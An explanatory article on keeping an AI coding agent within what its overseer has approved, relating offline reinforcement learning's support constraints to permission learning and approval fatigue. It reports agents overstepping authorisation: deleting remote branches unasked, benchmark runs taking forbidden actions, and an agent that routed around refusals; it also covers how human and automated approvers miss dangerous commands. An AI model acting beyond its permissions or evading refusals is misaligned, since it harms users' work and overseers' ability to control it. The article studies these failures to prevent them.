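# Keeping an AI agent's learned behaviour within what people have approved

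## What it means to stay within the support of approvals

An AI agent that works on someone's behalf can run commands, change files and send data over a network. Many agents ask before taking a consequential step, and the overseer (the person or body that grants, limits and withdraws the agent's permissions) answers yes or no. These answers form an approval record, which lists each action the agent proposed, the situation at the time and the verdict. It makes sense for the agent to learn from this record, because asking for something a 601st time after 600 approvals wastes everybody's attention. But the record covers only the requests the agent has made, and the agent will eventually meet a case that nobody has ruled on.

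An agent stays within the support of approvals if it acts alone only where people have already approved acting, and asks or holds back everywhere else. Two research fields are relevant to this: offline reinforcement learning, which studies how a program can learn good behaviour from a fixed dataset without misjudging actions the dataset lacks, and permission learning, which predicts from past decisions whether a person would allow a new action. The two have mostly developed separately. For example, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission predictor that was trained on the answers of 205 people and matched their decisions 85.1% of the time. The predictor combines a prompted language model with collaborative filtering, which infers one person's preferences from those of similar people, and uses no offline reinforcement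 learning. Joining the two fields therefore takes a fair amount of inference.

### A thousand requests

Suppose a coding agent has made 1,000 requests to a developer over some months, with these results:

| Requested action | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 600 | 0 |
| Edit a source file | 290 | 10 |
| Install a package | 72 | 8 |
| Push to a feature branch | 11 | 1 |
| Push to the main branch | 0 | 8 |
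| Delete a remote branch | never requested | never requested |

Programmers keep parallel versions of a project, called branches. "Pushing" uploads changes to the server that a team shares. A feature branch holds one piece of unfinished work, and the main branch is the version everyone else builds on. A remote branch is a branch stored on the shared server, and deleting one can destroy a colleague's work.

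The numbers are made up, but the last row resembles a real incident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The example's overall approval rate of 97.3% is also close to the real figure for Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts at 97%. A rate that high raises the question of how many approvals users gave without reading what they were approving.

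### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the agent's situation, which here includes the contents of the project, the task, the current branch, and whether the tests pass. In each state the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward*, a numerical score for what happened. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

Because an action can pay off much later, the agent adds up future rewards and counts distant ones for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The *Q-value* of an action is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy π afterwards:

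Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | state s, action a, then π ]

An ordinary reinforcement learner finds Q-values by trying actions, but an offline learner has to use data that has already been collected. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as finding the best policy possible from a static set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A human or machine *behaviour policy* produced those actions. The paper gives medicine as one motivating case, because letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable. Similarly, a coding agent shouldn't delete remote branches to learn what happens. Offline learning is difficult because a policy can outperform the behaviour in the data only by acting differently, so the learner has to estimate what would happen if it took actions whose results it never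 saw.

### Approved support and operating region

The usual way to limit those guesses is to restrict the learner to the *support* of the data. *LASER* (2026) gives the standard definition of the support of a probability distribution p, written supp(p), as the set of points x with p(x) > 0. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) states the matching constraint on a learned policy π, which is that π(a|s) = 0 wherever the behaviour policy gives π_β(a|s) = 0. The learned policy may not take an action in a state where the behaviour policy would never have taken it.

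Nobody observes the true distribution, so in practice people estimate support from counts of recorded actions. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) treats an action as supported in a state when its share of the actions recorded there exceeds a small threshold ε. A state that does not occur in the data has no supported actions.

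Applied to permissions, the idea gives the *approved support*, the set of situation-action pairs that people have actually approved. In the example, this set contains at most 973 pairs. The developer approved 290 particular edits to particular files. A summary such as "editing source files" also covers edits that nobody has seen, so placing the whole category inside the approved support requires *extrapolation*. This means treating a pair absent from the data as if the verdicts on pairs in the data also applied to it.

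The *operating region* is the set of all pairs in which the agent may act without asking. If an agent extrapolates, its operating region is larger than its approved support, sometimes vastly so. For example, Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with automated checks, lets the agent write and edit any file inside the project directory without consulting its classifier. This rule covers an unlimited number of edits, regardless of what the user has approved before, because version control makes them reviewable.

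When applied to approvals, the standard estimate of support can exclude actions that the developer usually approves. If the table described a single state, feature-branch pushes would make up 11 of the 973 approved actions (1.1%) and package installs 7.4%, so a threshold of ε = 2% would exclude the pushes and keep the installs. Yet the developer approved 92% of the requested pushes and 90% of the requested installs. The threshold measures how common an action is, which depends largely on how often the agent had reason to ask. This is reasonable for estimating value, since estimates for rare actions are noisy, but it doesn't measure what the developer permits. Eleven approvals are still weaker evidence of permission than seventy-two.

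### Value error and authorisation error

A *value error* is a wrong estimate of how well an action will turn out. Offline reinforcement learning developed to guard against such errors. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) traced the failure of standard algorithms on fixed datasets to the unrealistic values these algorithms assign to unseen state-action pairs. They therefore kept the learner near the data.

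An *authorisation error* is a wrong judgement that the overseer would allow an action. An agent can make this error even when its value estimate is accurate. Suppose thousands of earlier pushes to the main branch, made by people, show that a change with passing tests almost always goes in without trouble. The agent can then estimate precisely that pushing such a change has a high Q-value. But the developer has still refused all eight requests, perhaps because a colleague is supposed to review every change first. More data about outcomes would make the value estimate more precise but would not change whether the push is allowed. An approved action can also turn out badly, as when the developer approves installing a package that then breaks the build.

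*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes an everyday example of the first kind, in which an agent reads its user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. The information is useful, but the assigned task didn't include permission to access it.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of the gap. It tested agents on 286 tasks, each with criteria for completion and a separate list of actions outside what the user had authorised. The forbidden actions were left technically possible. Four models in 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. The agents completed the task in 6,327 runs, and in 1,209 of those (19.1%) they also took a forbidden action. Across the configurations, the completion rate and the rate of unauthorised action were uncorrelated. GLM 5.3 completed almost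 every task and had the three highest rates of completing tasks while also taking unauthorised actions. Completion is a crude measure of value, and the count misses any unauthorised actions that the lists did not anticipate, but the figures are strong evidence against assuming that a competent agent will stay within what its user has authorised.

Whether an action does harm is also a poor guide to whether it is authorised. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action directly damaged safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action did such damage and 20.8% where it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent corrected only for causing harm would not be corrected when it overstepped harmlessly.

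In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an operation overeager when the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. In paired scenarios, they kept the task and files identical and removed only the passage that spelled out the scope of consent. The rate of overeager runs in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, although the agent was no less skilled. The 0.0% is not strong evidence that the agent understood the boundaries, since Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent given the explicit text simply matches its actions against it. In both benchmarks, the authorisation comes from the user's instruction. They show that the two errors are separate, but not how well an agent could learn the boundary from a log of verdicts.

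Giving refused actions a large negative reward does not fully capture permission. It would work to some extent for the eight refused pushes, but a Q-value is a sum, so a benefit of 12 outweighs a penalty of 10, even though the developer who refused never said that a large enough benefit would make the push acceptable. Even an infinite penalty leaves open whether it applies to deleting a remote branch, which is again a question of what the developer has authorised.

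### How far the two fields line up

The correspondence between the fields is good enough to be useful. It is an analogy drawn here from the definitions, and it runs roughly like this:

| Offline reinforcement learning | Approval record |
|---|---|
| State | Situation in which the agent makes a request |
| Action | Proposed action |
| Behaviour policy | The agent's proposals, filtered by the overseer's verdicts |
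| Reward | No real counterpart; the verdict comes nearest |
| Support of the data | Approved support |
| Actions open to the learned policy | Operating region |
| Pessimism: assume that an unknown action has low value | Assume that an unknown action is not allowed, and ask |

The comparison first becomes strained in the row for the behaviour policy. An offline dataset contains actions that somebody took, whereas an approval record contains verdicts on proposals, and 27 of the 1,000 proposals never became actions. If an offline learner sees only the 973 executed actions, it can't distinguish pushing to the main branch from deleting a remote branch, because both are absent. But the developer refused the first all eight times the agent proposed it, and the second has never come up. If the learner instead sees all 1,000 proposals without their verdicts, a support constraint would allow pushes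 to the main branch, because the agent did propose them. Neither dataset captures the information in refusals unless each verdict is kept as a separate label. That information may also extend to neighbouring cases, since eight refusals to touch the shared main branch are at least a hint about deleting other things on the same server.

Refused actions also have no observed outcome. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced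 the decision. Any estimate of how the coding agent's edits turn out is therefore based only on the 290 that the developer approved. If the ten refused edits were the worst ones, the estimate is too optimistic.

The problem is different for permissions. The bank lacks the label it wants to predict, whereas a permission learner predicts the verdict and has one for each of the 1,000 proposals, including the refused ones. It has no verdicts on actions the agent never proposed, and the agent's habits of asking determined which actions those were.

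Another difference is that trying an unknown action reveals its consequences but not whether it was permitted. Ni and colleagues object to treating unsupported actions as bad. They argue that these actions are only uncertain, and that a policy that can still learn after deployment should keep some of them available because experience will show which are good. This argument is sensible for value but does not carry over to permissions. If the agent deletes a remote branch and nobody misses it, the agent has learned that the branch was dispensable, but not that deleting it was allowed.

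Asking does settle that, and a permission learner can ask, whereas an offline learner by definition gets no new data. Levine and colleagues present two error bounds that suggest how much this could matter. If a policy imitates correct actions from a fixed dataset and has error rate ε on familiar situations, its number of mistakes over a task of H steps can grow as H²ε, because one wrong step leads to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If the learner can also get correct answers for the situations its own policy leads it into, the growth falls to Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, ignoring constants, that means one mistake instead of 100. The parallel is loose because the answers in those theorems are best actions rather than permissions. There is also some direct evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped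 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the agents inclined to ask may just be the more careful ones.

Asking about everything, however, brings back the thousand interruptions. No two states of a software project are quite alike, so an agent that acted alone only on exact matches with its record would have to ask about nearly every edit. It has to extrapolate to some extent, which means judging whether eleven approved feature-branch pushes cover the next one, in a different repository, or whether 72 approved installs cover a package that nobody on the team has heard of. Anthropic found its automated approver weakest at these judgements. The approver let through 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it.

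The other question is how the overseer can know what the agent now treats as allowed. The developer in the example has given 973 approvals one at a time and has never seen the operating region that a learner would build from them. Measuring that region requires a way to count pairs that nobody has ever requested. The region must also be shown in a form that the developer can read and correct before the agent reaches the remote branches.

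## What a record of approvals does and does not show

The developer in the example approved 973 requests. Learning from those approvals assumes that the developer read each request and would give the same answer again. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how people respond to permission prompts, which several groups studied in 2026.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about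 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions, so a poor human score helped its case. The setting was also artificial. The testers were paid to get through a session and had no project of their own to lose, so they may well have clicked faster than someone whose production database was at stake. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have slowed them down. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% might come from the mix of people, because fast clickers get through more prompts and so make up more of the group that had already seen 50. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that he accepted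 that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he pointed out that auto mode still misses 11% of the commands.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they read, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan contains more to dislike and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. Still, users clearly do object when they have an opinion about what they see.

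Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. This was true of 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. So a developer's general diligence is a poor guide to whether their approvals are sound. Similarly, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*,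 people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under user-written policies.

Field data are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was good, or they may have stopped checking it. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality directly. This matters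 for a permission learner, because later approvals are better evidence than early ones if reviewers had learned that the work was good, but worse evidence if they were approving out of habit.

Fatigue may not be the only cause. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets occur in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Reading a command differs from searching an image, so the effect may differ in size. If it still occurs, reviewers will miss a larger share of dangerous requests from a better-behaved agent, because those requests will be rarer.

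### What a few missed commands do to a rule

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that reviewers block 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and that they refuse 3% of requests overall, as Claude Code's users do. The danger rate is an assumption, and combining a laboratory figure with one from ordinary use is rough. Out of 10,000 requests, the reviewers would then produce this record:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
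|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8.6 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,691.4 | 298.6 | 9,990 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The record contains about nine dangerous approvals, which look just like the other 9,691. A rule that lets the agent do anything a person has once approved admits all nine. It also makes each mistake permanent, because the agent stops asking about a command once someone has approved it. Without the rule, an inattentive click lets through one bad command, and the developer has another chance to catch it the next time the agent asks.

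The table also shows that a single approval only slightly changes the chance that a request is dangerous. That chance is 1 in 1,000 before review and 8.6 in 9,700, or 0.89 in 1,000, after an approval. A refusal changes it much more, to 4.5 in 1,000, but more than 99% of refused requests are still harmless. People turn those down because they are unnecessary, badly timed or the wrong approach.

A stricter rule could require several approvals of the same action before the agent may stop asking. If verdicts were independent, a dangerous action would be approved ten times out of ten with probability 0.864¹⁰, or 23%, and a harmless one 74% of the time. That is some improvement, but the verdicts are unlikely to be independent, because someone who approved a command without reading it yesterday will probably do the same today. At the 5% block rate seen late in sessions, a dangerous action would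 get ten straight approvals 60% of the time even if verdicts were independent.

When an overseer clicks approve without reading, the agent still acts with permission, because the overseer had the chance to refuse. That is a reasonable basis for assigning responsibility for the action just taken, but the click is weak evidence of what the overseer would allow after reading.

### What the decision depended on

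Even an attentive approval applies to a particular situation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Most were also more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when the access had clear bounds (81.3%). About two thirds were less willing to let an agent delete files or do something that didn't fit the task. More than half would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

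Several of these factors are properties of the situation rather than the command, so a log of only commands and verdicts omits them. Suppose the 72 package installs that the developer approved were all inside a disposable container, and the eight they refused would have changed their own laptop. The log would show a 90% approval rate for installs, even though the developer followed a rule without exceptions. A learner could then treat the 72 approvals as grounds for installing packages on the laptop. The remedy is to record the environment, the task and the extent of the access with each verdict, but nobody can list in advance everything that might sway a person. Salerno and colleagues' respondents also mentioned whether they were at work or on a personal project, which an agent might not know.

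In the same survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude from such accounts that repeated clicks on "allow" are not, by themselves, evidence that users want a system to make the same decision for them in future.

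That advice contradicts the simplest form of permission learning, in which more approvals mean more confidence. The evidence for it is self-reported, and the sample may over-represent users with strong views about permissions. But people are more likely to overstate their diligence than to understate it, and Anthropic's experiment, which observed behaviour, also supports the advice.

### Which cases reach a person

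Because people rule only on what the agent proposes, a record can go out of date when the agent changes. If the developer switches to a newer model that works differently, the new agent will propose different actions, and the old record may have little to do with them.

Cases also go missing from the record because people get tired of being asked. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users in these sessions have stopped judging individual actions, so there are no verdicts to record, and the fact that an action ran does not show that the user judged it acceptable. Only 20% of the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents do, so many may have no usable record to learn from.

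After being refused, an agent may also stop asking, so the record shows no further refusals. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. A learner that took the lack of further refusals as a sign that the interviewee was content would be wrong.

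The approval prompt limits what a person can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. These prompts show a command but not what it will do. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

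The row that looks safest in the example's table, "run tests", has this problem. The developer approved it 600 times out of 600. Running tests means executing the test files, which the agent can edit, along with any outside packages those files load. The developer saw the same few words each time, though the code behind them may have changed. The 600 approvals could cover the words in the prompt, the effects the developer expected, or everything the command did. The approved support is much smaller if they cover only the expected effects than if they cover everything the command did, and there is no way to tell from the log which reading is right.

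### Three ways to read silence

The developer has never said anything about deleting remote branches. If told to clean up old branches, the agent must still decide what to do. It could treat the silence as permission and delete the remote ones, as prohibition and leave them alone, or as no information and ask.

People fill such gaps fairly predictably. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) studied closure principles, the assumptions that complete an incomplete set of rules. Participants who learned the rules as prohibitions tended to infer that anything not expressly forbidden is permitted (the Liberty Principle), while those who learned them as permissions tended to infer that anything not expressly permitted is forbidden (the Residual Prohibition Principle). Participants who learned one rule of each kind still leaned towards liberty, but less so if the new action could do harm. *Reasoning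 Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) reports inferences consistent with both principles in 115 adults, although children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive until about age five.

These inferences make sense if a teacher picks the examples. Someone who explains a workplace's rules to a newcomer by listing what is forbidden would presumably mention everything important, so an action missing from the list is probably fine. If they list what the newcomer may do instead, the list is presumably complete. Nichols and Gaus derived their predictions from this kind of reasoning.

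The agent, not a teacher, chose the cases in an approval record. It asked whenever it happened to need something, and the developer only answered. Remote branch deletion is absent because the agent never requested it, so we cannot infer from its absence what the developer would have put on a list, and neither closure principle has its usual justification. This is an inference from the psychology, as the experiments concerned rules that people learn and not logs of clicks. If the results do carry over, a developer who reads a summary of a record with 973 approvals and 27 refusals, or an engineer who writes rules from it, may assume too much freedom for cases outside the record, because it contains the mixture of permissions and prohibitions that made people lean towards liberty.

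Whether an agent treats silence in the record as prohibition or as no information, it acts alone only where it has approval. But an agent that assumes prohibition never asks about remote branches, so its record never gains a verdict on them, and it may leave useful work undone for years. If it instead treats silence as no information, it asks once and learns the answer, though this adds another prompt for a person who already gets too many.

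An overseer can also set a closure principle explicitly, for instance by telling the agent that anything unlisted is forbidden on the production server but allowed in a disposable test environment. The agent can then follow that instruction instead of guessing from the pattern of past requests.

### Repairing the record, and what it costs

One possible remedy is to weight each approval by how much attention it seems to have had, discounting those given within a second or at the end of a long session. However, response time is an unreliable measure of attention. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, most likely because requests sat longer in a queue. A slow response to a permission prompt might similarly mean that the developer was away. Discounting late approvals is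 right, but weighting can't add information, and the early approvals are weak evidence too. At the 17% block rate from early in Anthropic's sessions, and with the same 3% refusal rate as before, an approval lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.86 in 1,000. At the late block rate of 5%, it lowers the chance to 0.98 in 1,000.

Refusals deserve more weight than they usually get, since clicking "no" interrupts the work and people rarely do it by reflex. But their scope is unclear. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a password file with forbidding it to attempt anything that requires the password. A learner that interprets every refusal broadly will ask about a lot of harmless work, while one that interprets every refusal narrowly will try to get the same result another way. Interpreting a refusal too broadly usually does less harm, because an unnecessary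 question takes a few seconds to answer, while a deleted branch can destroy a week of a colleague's work.

Asking for a reason would clear up much of this. If people refuse 3% of prompts, a short menu after each refusal ("not needed now", "not this way", "never") would appear about 30 times per 1,000 requests, which seems bearable. Asking for reasons after approvals would be harder to justify, because people who are rushed, tired or overloaded would probably type anything to dismiss the question. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% already reduced or skipped their reading of the agent's own reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

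Re-checking old approvals lets a person consider them calmly and see their effects. But a random sample is inefficient when mistakes are rare. If nine of 9,700 approvals are dangerous, a sample of 500 has about a 62% chance of containing none of them. Concentrating on actions that delete things, send data out or change permissions is better, although this works only for dangers that someone thought to list. Yu and colleagues also suggest flagging a reviewer's long runs of approvals for a second look, and rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's pull requests.

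The people who re-check face the rare-target problem themselves. Many airports deal with it by projecting stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and identifies those who miss too much. A permission system could plant dangerous requests in the same way, much as Anthropic's study did, to measure how often a given developer catches them. The evidence that planting targets improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that planted images sometimes look artificial, which could make them less effective.

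*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting such test cases "does not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two people examine each image. A team may therefore find it simpler to have a second reviewer check the few requests that delete or publish something. A developer working alone has no second reviewer, so planted requests are the most direct way to find out how reliable their approvals are.

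## Allowing only actions found in the data

Once the developer has repaired the approval record as far as possible, by adding the circumstances of each verdict and removing most of the careless approvals, the most cautious way to use it is to let the agent take only the actions it contains. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning arrived at a similar rule in 2019 to guard against errors in value estimates.

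### Why the learner drifts towards unseen actions

Q-learning, a standard way to estimate Q-values, works through one recorded step at a time. Each step has a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. The program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The dataset supplies the reward and the next state, but not a′. The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including those nobody took there. A neural network still produces a number for these untried actions, as it does for any input.

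Suppose five actions are available in s′, each with a true value of 5. The network estimates the two that appear in the data at 4.9 and 5.1, and the three that don't at 2, 5 and 8. Those last three estimates are right on average, but the target uses the maximum, 8, so it is about 3 too high. The error enters Q(s, a), then the values of actions that lead to s, and so on backwards. When the finished policy reaches s′, it takes the action rated 8.

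A program that could act would soon find the mistake, because it would try the action, collect 5 and lower its estimate. With a fixed dataset, it can't try the action, so the estimate stays at 8. Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error*. They attribute it to missing data, to small samples that can misrepresent what usually follows an action, and to training that concentrates on pairs common in the dataset even if the new policy rarely meets them.

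The errors also accumulate. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Fu and colleagues showed that the error in a Q-value is at most the error of the latest update plus γ times the worst expected error one step later. If each update adds an error of up to δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ for γ = 0.99. When they trained a standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot, its scores were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and more data of the same kind did not close the gap.

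Fujimoto and colleagues had demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They trained DDPG, a widely used algorithm at the time, on three datasets without letting it act:

| Dataset | Source of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A million training steps by another DDPG agent, with a lot of random noise in its actions | Much worse than the agent that collected the data, with unstable value estimates |
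| Concurrent | The experience of a second DDPG agent, which acted and learned from the same data at the same time | Much worse than the acting agent in every trial |
| Imitation | A million steps by a fully trained agent | Soon took actions the expert would not take, and failed to learn |

The concurrent experiment isolates the cause best, because both agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one could test its own guesses. The imitation experiment is the closest to an approval record. An expert makes few mistakes, so expert data contain little evidence against an optimistic guess about a bad action. Approved actions also provide little such evidence, because the developer's refusals removed many of the actions that would have shown what goes wrong. In contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that unconstrained learning often did well on data from a random policy, where every action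 appears.

### The batch-constrained rule

Remedies differ in how they treat the unseen actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers their estimated values, and safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) returns to a baseline policy where data are thin. Fujimoto and colleagues took the unseen actions out of the maximum. The simplest version of their method, batch-constrained Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry per state-action pair and updates it like this:

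Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum taken only over a′ for which (s′, a′) is in B

Here B is the dataset, or batch, and α is the step size. In the example with five actions, the maximum now covers only the estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, so the target is off by about 0.1 instead of 3.

A policy is *batch-constrained* if every state-action pair it can reach is in the batch. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, extrapolation error is zero for all reward functions exactly when the policy is batch-constrained. One recorded example of an action in a state is enough to show its result, so the batch matches the real environment wherever the policy goes. If results vary by chance, the batch shows only the proportions in a finite sample, and matching the true probabilities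 exactly may take infinitely many examples.

Some of the guarantees also require a *coherent* batch, in which every state a recorded action leads to also appears as a starting point, unless the task ends there. A log of complete episodes meets this condition.

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation error is zero for all reward functions exactly when the policy is batch-constrained | Deterministic environment |
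| A batch-constrained policy exists | Deterministic environment; coherent batch that contains the starting state |
| The method finds the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the batch | Deterministic environment; coherent batch; suitably shrinking step sizes; unlimited updates on every recorded transition |
| The method finds the best policy of all | Unlimited experience of every possible pair; suitably shrinking step sizes |

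A software project meets few of these conditions. The same install command can fetch a different version tomorrow, and a colleague may push a change between two of the agent's steps. A log isn't coherent if it omits the steps an agent takes without asking, such as reading files. Exact states rarely recur, so the table would usually have no entry for the agent's current state.

The tabular rule is also useful for permissions, although Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned only with value. If the batch contains only approved actions, a batch-constrained policy takes only approved state-action pairs, so its operating region lies inside the approved support. This follows from the definition and doesn't require a deterministic environment. If chance leads the agent to a state outside the batch, the rule allows no action, and the agent has to ask.

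### Replacing the table with networks

Fujimoto and colleagues handled states that never repeat by replacing the table with neural networks, in a method called batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model, trained on the batch, proposes n actions that resemble the recorded ones for the current state. A perturbation network shifts each proposal by at most Φ in either direction, so the agent can consider nearby actions without needing a huge number of samples. A Q-network then picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ roughly imitates the data. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

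The fourth network is a second Q-network. The learning target combines the two Q-networks' estimates, with weight λ on the lower one and 1 − λ on the higher. The estimates tend to be close together only where the networks have data. With λ = 0.75, a familiar action with estimates of 6.0 and 6.2 counts as 6.05. An unfamiliar action with estimates of 4 and 9 counts as only 5.25, although its average estimate is higher.

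On every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. When the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, BCQ did far better than that expert. Only plain imitation of a good expert outperformed it. The proofs cover the tabular version of BCQ, not the version that uses neural networks, so the latter stays within the data only if its generative model does. Fujimoto and colleagues report that with slightly different settings BCQ sometimes failed late in training on one task, and they suspect that the generative model had begun to propose unfamiliar actions.

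The perturbation step also assumes that a small change to an action has a small effect. That is usually reasonable for the force on a robot's joint, but changing one word of a coding agent's push command can redirect it from a feature branch to the main branch.

### When frequency stands in for permission

Commands are separate options, not points on a scale, and BCQ has a simpler version for such cases. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a model G to estimate how likely the behaviour policy is to take each action in a state. An action remains available only if

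G(a | s) / max over â of G(â | s) > τ

The rule therefore compares each action with the most common one. Setting τ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and τ = 1 gives imitation. The experiments used τ = 0.3. If all the developer's approvals came from a single context, that threshold would give these results:

| Action | Approved | Relative frequency | Available at τ = 0.3 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
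| Run tests | 600 | 1.00 | Yes | 100% |
| Edit a source file | 290 | 0.48 | Yes | 97% |
| Install a package | 72 | 0.12 | No | 90% |
| Push to a feature branch | 11 | 0.02 | No | 92% |
| Push to the main branch | 0 | 0 | No | 0% |
| Delete a remote branch | 0 | 0 | No | No verdicts |

Like the 2% threshold applied earlier to the same record, this rule measures how common an action is. It gives the same result for pushes to a feature branch as for pushes to the main branch, and whether it allows an action depends on how often the agent did unrelated things. If the agent had run tests 200 times and made 200 edits, the same 72 approved installs would have a relative frequency of 0.36 and would pass.

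Treating everything as one context exaggerates the problem, because in practice G depends on the state. Installing a package may well be the most common action right after an error about a missing package, and the score would then allow installs where they are routine.

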